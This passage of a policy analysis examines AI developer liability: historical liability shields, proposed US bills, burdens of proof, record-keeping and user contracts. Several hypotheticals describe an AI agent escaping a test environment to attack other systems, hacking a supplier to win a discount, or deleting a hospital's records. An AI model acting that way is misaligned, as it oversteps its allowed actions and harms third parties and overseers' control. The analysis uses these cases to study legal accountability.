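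The loss of the right to sue reduced a plane's annual chance of an accident by about 11%, from a baseline of roughly 0.74%. Helland and Tabarrok got almost the same result from planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. The effect vanished when they repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, which suggests that it wasn't just a peculiarity of 18-year-old planes. Tabarrok wrote in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the final version of the study put the reduction at 13.6%.

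Owners retired more of their old planes and flew far less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. They also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. The evidence that they flew fewer hours overall was weak.

Helland and Tabarrok explain this with a model. If an accident causes a loss L and the manufacturer pays a share s of it, the owner bears the remaining (1 − s)L. Each has reason to spend on safety only up to its own share. Full liability (s = 1) gives the manufacturer the right incentive but makes the owner too careless, and no liability (s = 0) does the reverse. Reducing s should therefore make owners more careful and manufacturers less careful, but the model does not predict which effect is larger. The design of an old plane cannot change, so the study measured only the owners' response. It therefore does not show that shielding manufacturers of new planes from liability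 would prevent accidents.

### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of material from DuPont. DuPont's sales to Vitek for these implants came to a few thousand dollars. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 suits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

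DuPont stopped supplying the makers of permanent implants. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Pacemaker and heart valve companies had trouble getting materials, although the lawsuits did not involve their products.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new inventions by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because publicity about failures could have reduced demand for them anyway. After 1990, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected, a drop of 36%. American companies' patents fell more than those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. That makes the loss of suppliers a more likely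 cause than a general loss of interest in implants.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and the industry at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not fully count the injuries some of those devices might have caused.

Congress responded with a narrow law, the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the act, a supplier is generally not liable for an implant unless it also made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the agreed specifications. The supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case before most discovery begins. Patients can still sue the implant's maker. If the maker cannot pay and has the same owner as the supplier, the court can hold the supplier liable instead.

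Implant patents recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

The study is often useful to opponents of liability, but Galasso and Luo do not conclude that liability usually discourages invention. They cite two earlier studies that found liability encouraged invention on average, probably because companies that might be sued invest in safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later study of lawsuits against device makers, found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories targeted by the suits. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not slow their patenting.

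### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The table compares the conditions that made these limits reasonable with those that frontier developers face.

| Industry | Was supply at risk? | Could victims be identified? | Did an agency approve the product first? | Could insurance cover the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Evacuees, yes; people with cancer years later, often not | Yes | Only up to a limit |
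| Childhood vaccines | Yes | Usually, from medical records | Yes | Not reliably, so a tax paid instead |
| Small aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a high price |
| Implant materials | Yes | Yes | The implants, but not the materials | Yes, but at a cost out of proportion to sales |
| Frontier AI | No clear sign yet | Sometimes | No | Ordinary harm, probably; catastrophes, mostly not |

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT on the market while fighting dozens of suits. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, but those chats were the use that had allegedly led to Sewell Setzer's death. The case for a shield would be stronger if developers could show that fear of lawsuits had stopped them from selling diagnostic tools to hospitals. A supporter of the shield could fairly object that the public rarely notices when a company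 decides not to launch a product. Galasso and Luo detected the missing implants by comparing patents and FDA applications for implants with those for other devices.

A no-fault fund needs a workable rule for deciding who qualifies. Doctors know which vaccine a child received, and researchers can study millions of doses of the same product. But an AI developer may replace its model several times in a year, and people poisoned with a chemical weapon may never learn which model helped to design it. A fund might still work for a narrower kind of accident, such as an agent escaping from a developer's test environment and damaging other companies' systems, because the logs may show exactly what the agent did.

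The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is regulation. Nobody has to approve a frontier model before its release. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assumed that many safety practices were still at an early stage and that regulators had limited expertise and access to information. State laws have since required safety plans and, in Illinois, outside audits, but no American agency has the kind of powers over AI models that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors. Without such an agency, a Price-Anderson Act for AI would compensate victims but do little to make careless developers more careful.

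A shared pool would also be harder to build for AI. Nuclear operators can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million for each of 95 reactors, whereas five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each. Trout argues that ordinary insurance typically excludes catastrophic AI risks. He proposes a specialized insurer to cover them, ideally one that the developers own together, but doubts that it would form unless the government intervened. He also favors channeling liability to the developers, since an insurer can supervise a few large developers more closely than thousands of their customers.

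Illinois SB 3444 offered immunity for disasters on a nuclear scale without requiring insurance, a shared pool or any other source of payment for victims.

The aircraft law fits AI poorly too. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it at any time, but Cessna could not do that with a plane it had sold in 1976. Pilots also take care partly because they are usually aboard in a crash. A law firm that could not sue the developer over invented citations might check citations more carefully, but a criminal who uses a model to steal from strangers has no such reason to be careful. The 1994 law preserved the claims of people on the ground, who could do nothing to prevent a crash, and the victims of AI-assisted crimes are in the same position.

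Developers might prefer to compare themselves with DuPont, since they sell a general-purpose input that other companies build into products. The comparison works best when the other company made the dangerous choice. If a startup builds a therapy app on a general model and turns off the crisis safeguards, the developer resembles a supplier of raw material. But if the model encourages suicide despite the startup's precautions, the developer looks more like Vitek, because the developer designed and trained the part that failed.

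### Small and open-weight developers

Fear of liability could hurt small developers most. OpenAI can pay lawyers for years, but legal fees could bankrupt a startup with $2 million in the bank even if it won its case. The implant study gives this argument some support. Patents fell among companies of every size, but less among the six largest patent holders. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could arise in AI if large suppliers stop serving startups for fear of being sued over the startups' products.

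Developers of open-weight models publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. They usually cannot see how people use their copies, and they usually cannot restore removed safeguards or recall the model. Under strict liability, a university team could owe damages for a stranger's misuse of a model it gave away years earlier. If American teams stopped publishing models for that reason, startups could switch to foreign models, whose developers may be hard to sue.

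This is a better argument against strict liability than against negligence. Under Learned Hand's formula, a team that releases a small model for sorting recipes has to take very little care, because the model is unlikely to cause much harm. An open-weight developer whose model could help make a biological weapon should take more care before release, because it can't correct a mistake afterward. Being unable to recall the model also doesn't excuse the developer for skipping a test it could have run.

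The argument also does not support the shields that would help large developers most. SB 3444 covered only developers of the largest models. A startup below the bill's thresholds would have remained fully liable while its largest competitors gained immunity and therefore cheaper insurance.

Legislators who want to protect small and open-weight developers could adapt the 1998 implant law. They could let a developer seek early dismissal if someone else's modification caused the harm, but keep the developer liable for dangers in the version it released. A developer whose model became useful for fraud only after a stranger retrained it could leave the case before paying for years of discovery. If the original model was just as useful for fraud and a cheap test would have shown this, the victim could still sue the developer for negligence.

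## How can duties be written so that injured people can enforce them?

An injured person can still lose after a liability shield is removed. No statute shielded Character Technologies from Megan Garcia's suit, but at trial she would still have had to prove a defect or carelessness and connect it to her son's death, relying largely on the company's own records. Legislators can make each of those steps easier or harder.

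Six recent texts try to make it easier for injured people to sue, and two are law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, abolishes one defense. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into their own law, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

The other four are American proposals. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat capable general-purpose models as products, and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would impose strict liability for disasters.

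Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What must an injured person prove? | What makes that easier? | Main limit |
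|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force | Whatever the ordinary claim requires | The developer cannot blame the AI's autonomy | The developer can still say the harm was unforeseeable |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9 | A defect, damage and the link between them | Disclosure of evidence, and presumptions in hard cases | No claim for discrimination or purely financial loss |
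| AI LEAD Act | Introduced, not passed | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect | Violating a product safety rule makes the product defective | Claims of careless design usually require a safer alternative |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | A defect under the state's existing law | Missing records can count against the developer | A loose definition of who is covered |
| ARCH Act | Model bill | That a frontier model caused a catastrophe | No need to prove fault | No help with smaller harms |
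| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Harm caused by a developer's AI agent, but not carelessness | Reasonable care is no defense | Concerns agents, not every AI product |

### Carelessness, defects and strict liability

Courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if they consider AI socially useful, the law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, so legislators who want to give plaintiffs an easier standard will have to write it into law.

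The AI LEAD Act lets an injured person sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is a strict liability claim, which can succeed even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

A plaintiff who claims careless design must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The Raines can point to ChatGPT's earlier behavior, since they allege that it used to refuse to discuss self-harm. But if a model develops an unexpected way of breaking into computers, nobody outside the company may know how to train one that wouldn't. The bill waives the need to prove an alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable". That might cover a talking toy that gives children instructions for self-harm, but it would not help in less clear cases.

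The bill requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design only when they claim careless design, so a plaintiff could try to avoid this requirement by claiming strict liability instead. The developer would reply that a product isn't unreasonably dangerous if nobody knew how to make it safer. Adding a sentence stating that strict liability claims do not require an alternative design would settle the matter. Manufacturers could fairly object that a jury might then find a useful product unreasonably dangerous because of a risk that no one can remove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the existing bill to a source businesses will find familiar, a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an organization of conservative state legislators and companies.

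The AI LEAD Act also has a timing problem, because the defect must exist "at the time of sale or distribution". If a chatbot was safe when a user signed up in January but became dangerous after an update in May, the developer could argue that it distributed the product in January. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer stays responsible for defects that come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. American drafters could get much the same result by treating each update as a new distribution.

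The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill keeps each state's existing tests for a defect and adds factors for the court to consider. One is whether the model gave people a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand it. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders in a minute and asks a clerk to approve each one. The developer could claim that a human was in control, but under the bill a safeguard that nobody can realistically use does not rule out a defect. Whether people can "understand" a model makes more sense as one factor among several than as a strict requirement, which every model on the market would fail because even developers cannot fully explain their models.

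That bill covers more developers than its title suggests. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or who controls a model that can handle two kinds of thinking and could cause severe psychological harm without human control. A startup with a small companion chatbot could be covered. The ARCH Act joins its two conditions with "and", which limits it to the largest developers. Legislators should choose between those words deliberately, because "and" would free the startup from the duties, and people it injured could not enforce them.

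The ARCH Act's thresholds resemble those in SB 3444 but have the opposite effect. Strict liability would begin at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Below those levels, victims would keep their ordinary claims. A factory owner would have to prove fault after a $900 million accident but not after a $1.1 billion one, so the developer would no longer owe less for the larger accident.

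Strict liability rewards precautions that a plaintiff could never prove were missing. A developer deciding whether to delay a release for three months to study a strange test result has more reason to do so if it will have to pay for a disaster regardless of fault. This is a better argument for the rule than the institute's, which compares frontier AI to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. Opponents can reply that courts apply the rule to blasting because they know how often it goes wrong, whereas nobody has comparable figures for AI, and most uses of a frontier model are harmless.

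Some of the ARCH Act's wording could defeat its purpose. It allows suits by "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but no single victim suffers 100 deaths, so the clause should cover anyone injured in a catastrophe. Its rule for open-weight releases depends on the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. It also requires the model to have "caused" the harm, and a developer would argue that the terrorist who used the model caused it. SB 3444 handled this better by covering harm that a model "caused or materially enabled".

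The CLAIM Act draft would make developers strictly liable for accidents of any size caused by their AI agents, even if the developers took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suppose a business asks an agent to negotiate a discount, and the agent hacks the supplier to find its lowest price. The main American hacking law requires intent, and neither the business nor the developer intended a crime. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's conduct, even if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The supplier could still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove a lack of reasonable care.

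A rival bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc reported. This is a weaker standard than strict liability. The bill also covers companies that operate agents and adds criminal penalties, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

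Making the developer pay for everything an agent does would give the developer's customers too little reason to be careful. If the business told its agent to get the price by any means necessary, it deserves part of the blame. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, as saying it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for their instructions. A statute could let the supplier recover its full damages from the developer, and let the developer recover the business's share from the business.

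Industry's broader objection is that even a negligence standard is too unpredictable. Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt", and that it is hard to say what care a software developer owes. Fathom, the organization where Ball was a fellow, argues that leaving reasonable care to juries could hamper innovation without making people much safer. But juries already judge doctors and engineers by this standard, with the help of expert witnesses. A non-exhaustive list of relevant precautions in the statute, like the one in the institute's product bill, can make verdicts more predictable.

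Legislators can also use different standards for different harms, such as keeping negligence for most injuries and adding strict liability for catastrophes. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared several approaches to AI agents and called for more study of how to combine them.

### Obeying the law as evidence of care

A developer that obeyed a safety statute will want the court to dismiss the case. The AI LEAD Act lets the court consider compliance, but "such compliance does not preclude as a matter of law" a finding of defect. Under the Act, a product that violates a safety rule is automatically defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. The drafters took both provisions almost word for word from the Restatement (Third) of Torts.

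Suppose a statute requires tests for chemical weapons risks. A developer runs them and the model passes, but an employee then finds a prompt that defeats every safeguard and tells managers, who ignore the warning. If complying with the statute were a complete defense, the jury would never hear about that warning.

Complying with a safety rule should not by itself clear a developer, even though breaking the rule counts conclusively against it, because legislatures usually write such rules as minimums and cannot anticipate every danger. Developers may think this unfair, but they deserve full protection only when the law forced them to make the product dangerous, a case the EU directive exempts. For example, if a privacy law required a chatbot to delete the messages that would have revealed a user's crisis, the developer should not have to pay damages for deleting them.

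The AI LEAD Act's rule on violations applies when a *product* fails to comply with a product safety statute, but California's SB 53 mostly regulates what developers do, such as whether they follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that skipped a promised test could argue that its model had not violated any statute. The drafters could close this gap by also covering a developer's violation of any duty meant to make AI models safer.

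The institute's product bill has a clear rule that compliance "does not by itself defeat liability", but the rule comes at the end of a subsection on indemnity contracts. A developer might argue that it applies only to those contracts. The wording is general enough that a court should reject that argument, but moving the rule into its own section would prevent the dispute.

### Standards that the developer doesn't write alone

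SB 3444 would have rewarded a developer for following a protocol it wrote itself. Under the institute's product bill, a court considers whether testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". Matching the rest of the industry is not enough if the whole industry tests too little, as in the tugboat case.

That gives a developer little certainty about how much testing will satisfy a court. An agency could set a few minimum tests and update them often, while courts remain free to find that reasonable care required more. Suppose the agency requires three weeks of testing for biological risks and the developer promises four. If the developer stops after three days, it has violated a binding rule. If it tests for four weeks but ignores an alarming result, a jury can still find it negligent.

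It is less clear what should happen if that developer stops after three and a half weeks. Automatically treating the broken promise as a defect would encourage companies to promise only the minimum. It would be better to let the jury consider the promise as evidence of what the company itself thought necessary.

States also let developers follow another government's rules instead of the state's, to spare them duplicate work. These equivalence clauses are risky because a company will choose the easiest substitute. SB 3444 accepted a federal testing agreement that didn't require models to pass the tests. Illinois SB 315 is much stricter because it treats a federal standard as equivalent only if the standard includes equally rigorous audits.

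Trahan's federal proposals would be a good test of that clause. The Great American AI Act would require outside audits and let the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would impose requirements that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits, according to a press release that Capitol Releases republished. But an audit could mean a week of reading a company's documents or three months of testing its models, so Illinois would have to compare what the auditors can see, who chooses them, and what happens if a developer fails an audit.

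An equivalence clause should also name the official who compares the federal standard with the state's, require that official to publish reasons, and end recognition of the federal standard if it becomes weaker. Complying with the federal standard should replace only the state's own paperwork and audits, and should not affect tort claims. Even a well-written clause cannot stop Congress from preempting the whole statute.

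### Who has to prove it

Who must prove a disputed fact matters most when the fact is uncertain. SB 3444 made the mistake of not specifying who had to prove recklessness. Under the Future of Life Institute's product bill, a developer that blames someone else's changes to a model must prove that the changes were substantial and that they caused the harm.

Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial change, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. If a startup adds a friendly personality to a general model and the model then encourages a user's suicide, the developer cannot avoid liability just by blaming the startup. The rule is harsher on open-weight developers, who could rarely use the exception for substantial changes because they know that strangers may remove a model's safeguards. A fairer rule might excuse them if they had tested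 how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards and reasonably judged it safe to publish.

The EU directive does more to help the victim. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

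If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that the defect or link exists. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut the presumption in all of these cases.

Copying that clause would help less in the United States than in parts of Europe. In some European courts, a judge must be almost certain of a fact, so letting a victim show that a defect is "likely" can make a real difference. American plaintiffs usually have to prove only that a fact is more likely than not. The EU directive also includes a defense that AI developers will probably use often. Unless a member state removes it, a company can escape liability if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under the company's control.

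The AI LEAD Act has a more useful rule for American courts. A jury may infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. If an agent deletes a hospital's records when a nurse asks it to rename a file, the hospital should not have to find the fault among the model's billions of parameters. The inference would be less helpful when a model gives bad medical advice, because the user may have left out an important symptom.

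The law might need a separate rule on who must prove causation. The $20 million safeguard described earlier has only an even chance of stopping any one disaster, so a victim cannot prove that it probably would have worked. If the developer instead has to prove that the safeguard probably wouldn't have worked, the developer loses on the same evidence.

Skipping the safeguard adds $30 million of expected harm, but the developer can expect to pay nothing if victims must prove causation and $60 million if it must disprove causation. Courts could make it pay the correct amount, $30 million, by holding it liable for half of every victim's loss. Some states do something similar in medical malpractice cases when a doctor's delay reduces a patient's chance of recovery.

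Presuming causation is simpler for a jury, and it should cost careful developers little extra because the victim would first have to prove that leaving out the safeguard was negligent. A developer would therefore owe nothing for omitting a precaution that cost more than it saved. But juries judging a disaster in hindsight may consider almost any omitted precaution negligent.

### Making developers keep the evidence

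A company ordinarily has to preserve evidence only once it expects a lawsuit, and by then it may have deleted the test results that matter. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep records, including test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior, for at least six years after release. If a developer cannot produce them, the court "may draw an adverse inference", meaning it may assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Without such a rule, a developer that kept no records could be harder to sue than one that documented its mistakes.

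The inference may not work in federal court, where many suits against out-of-state companies end up. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows an adverse inference over lost electronic records only if the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. A developer would argue that the federal rule overrides the state one. A safer clause would set a presumption about the claim itself: "If the required test records are missing, the court shall presume that the developer did not conduct the tests." Federal courts generally follow state law on the effect of such presumptions in state-law claims.

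A six-year retention period may also be too short. The ARCH Act allows a suit up to six years after the victim discovers an injury, so a developer could lawfully destroy its records while people still had time to sue. The period should begin when the developer withdraws the model and last as long as someone could bring a claim.

Keeping more records puts users' privacy at risk, because logs contain private conversations that a hacker could steal. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds in 2025 after a judge in a copyright case ordered it to keep chats that users had deleted. A statute could require developers to keep all their safety tests but only the conversations that their systems flag as dangerous. It should not require logs from an open-weight developer whose model runs on other people's computers.

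Filing deadlines also need careful drafting. The AI LEAD Act gives people four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This would help poisoning victims who learn only years later that a model designed the poison. The deadline does not run while the victim is a child.

According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also apply to suits filed after its enactment over earlier harm. Developers could reasonably object that a new standard cannot change how careful they were in the past. The institute's product bill is fairer because it applies only to later harm, though it includes harm from models already on the market.

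### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

After its customer service chatbot gave a grieving passenger false information about discounted fares, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal made the airline pay. California's AB 316 bars this defense in the state's courts by stopping a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

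AB 316 creates no strict liability, and defendants can still contest causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. A developer could therefore make much the same excuse by admitting responsibility for the agent but claiming that nobody could have foreseen what it did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article, argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused developers because the particular path to the harm was novel or obscure.

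A statute could require only that the developer could have foreseen "harm of the same general kind", not the exact way it happened. If a company knows that its agent might escape from a test environment and attack other computers, it should not avoid liability because the agent used an unknown flaw in a printer. The company could still argue that the whole kind of harm was unforeseeable.

The two model bills have a broader bar, which also stops a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The AI LEAD Act does something similar by defining a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors". Unless the claim is for strict liability, the plaintiff would still have to prove a lack of reasonable care, because neither approach makes unexpected behavior negligent in itself.

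### If legislators grant a safe harbor anyway

Legislators may have to offer some protection to get a safety bill passed. The invented clauses below would limit the damage.

| Condition | Invented clause | Loophole it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | "An auditor assigned by the state found the developer's safeguards adequate." | A developer approves its own work | Qualified auditors are scarce, so releases may wait |
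| Continuing compliance | "The developer was complying in all material respects when the harm occurred." | A developer cuts its monitoring after release | The parties will argue about which lapses are material |
| Loss for concealment | "A developer that knowingly withheld a significant safety finding has no protection." | A developer hides bad results to pass the audit | Plaintiffs will allege concealment in many cases |
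| Limited scope | "Protection covers only the risks and the model version that the auditor examined." | A developer uses a weapons audit against a claim over self-harm | Frequent updates mean frequent audits |

The developer should have to prove that it met every condition for protection, since it has the records. If it hid a finding, it should lose that protection even if the finding had nothing to do with the injury. Otherwise, a developer could hide several dangers and lose protection only for the one that hurt somebody.

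The kind of protection a law offers matters as much as the conditions for getting it. The least harmful arrangement would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but let those that pass an audit be liable only for negligence. With the $20 million safeguard, a developer can expect to pay $50 million under strict liability and $20 million under negligence. Passing the audit would therefore be worth $30 million to the developer, and victims would keep the negligence claims they have today.

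This would work even with a lax auditor, as long as the statute also made the developer disprove causation. A developer that skipped the safeguard would then still expect to pay $60 million for negligence, so it would have reason to buy the safeguard. If victims had to prove causation, the developer could pass a lax audit without the safeguard and expect to pay nothing.

The exchange would still leave people hurt by disasters that happen despite reasonable care to bear $30 million of expected harm that strict liability would have covered.

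The exchange requires a legislature to enact strict liability first, which developers will resist. If the legislature cannot do so, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for audited developers would do less damage than immunity. A victim could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the auditor never saw the model's most alarming test results.

### Rewriting SB 3444's central sentence

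SB 3444 provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it published two documents and did not act intentionally or recklessly. A sentence that preserved people's claims might read:

> A frontier developer is liable for any death, injury or property damage caused by its failure to take reasonable care in designing, testing, releasing or monitoring a frontier model. This liability applies even if the model acted autonomously or another person foreseeably misused it. Compliance with this act is evidence of reasonable care but not a defense.

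The new sentence begins by imposing liability instead of removing it. "Any death, injury or property damage" replaces "critical harms", so a person's claim no longer depends on how many other people were hurt. The new wording deliberately excludes purely financial loss, for which courts already restrict claims, because one faulty model could cost millions of businesses a little money each.

"Reasonable care" replaces the exception for intentional or reckless conduct. A company that never tested for an obvious danger could no longer defend itself by saying it did not know. The list of activities includes monitoring because SB 3444 required a developer to follow its protocol only before release. A company that dismissed its monitoring team a week after release would now have to justify the decision.

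The words about autonomy follow AB 316. The reference to misuse is more contentious. It would help the woman suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting show that the company owed a duty of care, but she would still have to prove that the gunman's misuse was foreseeable and that carelessness by OpenAI contributed to the attack. Legislators who find the reference too broad could limit it to kinds of misuse that the developer found in testing or that earlier incidents revealed.

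The final clause turns compliance from a shield into evidence, which a victim could answer by showing that the developer's protocol was too weak.

The sentence needs two other provisions alongside it. One should state that the act "does not limit" any other claim, as both model bills do, so that a developer cannot argue that the act allows only negligence claims and bars suits over defective products. The other should require developers to publish their safety protocols and follow them for as long as a model is in use, with penalties for violations. Deleting SB 3444's immunity without adding that duty would leave developers free to publish no safety protocols.

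## How can a law prevent escape by contract, insolvency or amendment?

A statute can impose a clear duty of care and still leave an injured person with almost nothing. The person may have accepted terms that limit any claim to $100. The developer may be bankrupt by the time a court rules, or the legislature may later repeal the duty but keep the protection from suits that came with it.

### What users and business customers agree to

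Americans with an individual ChatGPT account accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). The terms require disputes to go through "final and binding arbitration", a private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. They also bar class actions. A user can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

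Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let users go to court in San Francisco. But they cap damages at six months of fees, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. They also require individual users to indemnify Anthropic for losses related to their use of its services, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

Both companies' terms limit liability only as far as the law allows. California does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and its courts generally refuse to enforce releases for gross negligence. A child can also cancel most contracts. OpenAI still cited its limitation of liability in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

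Another mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration. The company relied on terms that limited its liability to $100 and that her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

These terms do not ordinarily bind people who never accepted them. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports a suit by the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed in a murder-suicide. OpenAI could hardly hold her to a contract that her killer had accepted. The Raines' wrongful death claim is for their own loss, but their survival action asserts claims that Adam could have brought himself, so OpenAI has a better argument that his terms apply to that action.

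Business customers give up more. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer must defend Anthropic against any outsider's claim "related to" anything the customer or its users submit to the model, and pay any judgment. Almost every harmful conversation starts with such an input. Suppose a startup builds a therapy app on Anthropic's model, and the family of a patient who died sues Anthropic. Anthropic could demand that the startup pay, even if the model had ignored the startup's instructions.

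The startup's one good reply would be that it owes nothing to the extent the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, breach of the agreement or "violations of law". The exception does not mention negligence, but if a statute required developers to take reasonable care, the startup could argue that a careless developer had violated the law.

Anthropic promises to defend its customers only against intellectual property claims. If the startup sued Anthropic over its own losses, it could recover at most a year's fees, but it could owe Anthropic an unlimited amount under the indemnity. An older, undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also made customers pay for claims related to the applications they built.

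A customer's agreement to indemnify the developer does not reduce what the patient's family can claim from the developer, because the family never signed it. It does weaken the developer's reason to fix the model, since the customer will pay for the harm. But the customer can pay only what it has, so an indemnity from a startup with $2 million would leave the developer to pay most of a $50 million judgment.

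Developers can fairly argue that the startup chose to offer therapy, wrote the app's instructions and knew its patients. But Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that small companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Each argument is right about some accidents, so the startup's share of the liability should depend on what it did.

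### Which terms a statute can void

The product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute follows that principle. It voids contracts that make anyone in the model's supply chain indemnify a developer for liability under the act, but lets the developer recover a share from others who helped cause the harm. The therapy startup would owe a share if it had turned off the crisis safeguards, and nothing if the model alone caused the harm.

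The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer. Liability insurance policies require insurers to do this, so the clause, read literally, would cancel the insurance that victims of a catastrophe would need most. Changing the phrase to "a person other than a frontier AI developer or an insurer" would fix this drafting error.

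The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a right or unreasonably limit liability, but it does not mention indemnities from customers. A developer would argue that an indemnity does not limit its liability and only determines who pays.

States have much less power over arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as fraud, so a state cannot single out arbitration for worse treatment. West Virginia's highest court refused to enforce arbitration clauses against nursing home patients in negligence suits over injury or death. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that position in *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012).

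The ARCH Act's ban on forced arbitration would probably fail for the same reason. OpenAI's terms invoke the Federal Arbitration Act. But that act protects only agreements to arbitrate, so a state can still void the $100 limit and the customer's indemnity. The state should put these provisions in separate sections from the arbitration ban, so that a court can strike down the ban and leave the others in force.

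A state can also let its attorney general, who never accepted the developer's terms, recover compensation for victims. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency seek damages for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had made no such agreement. However, victims then depend on an official to take up their case.

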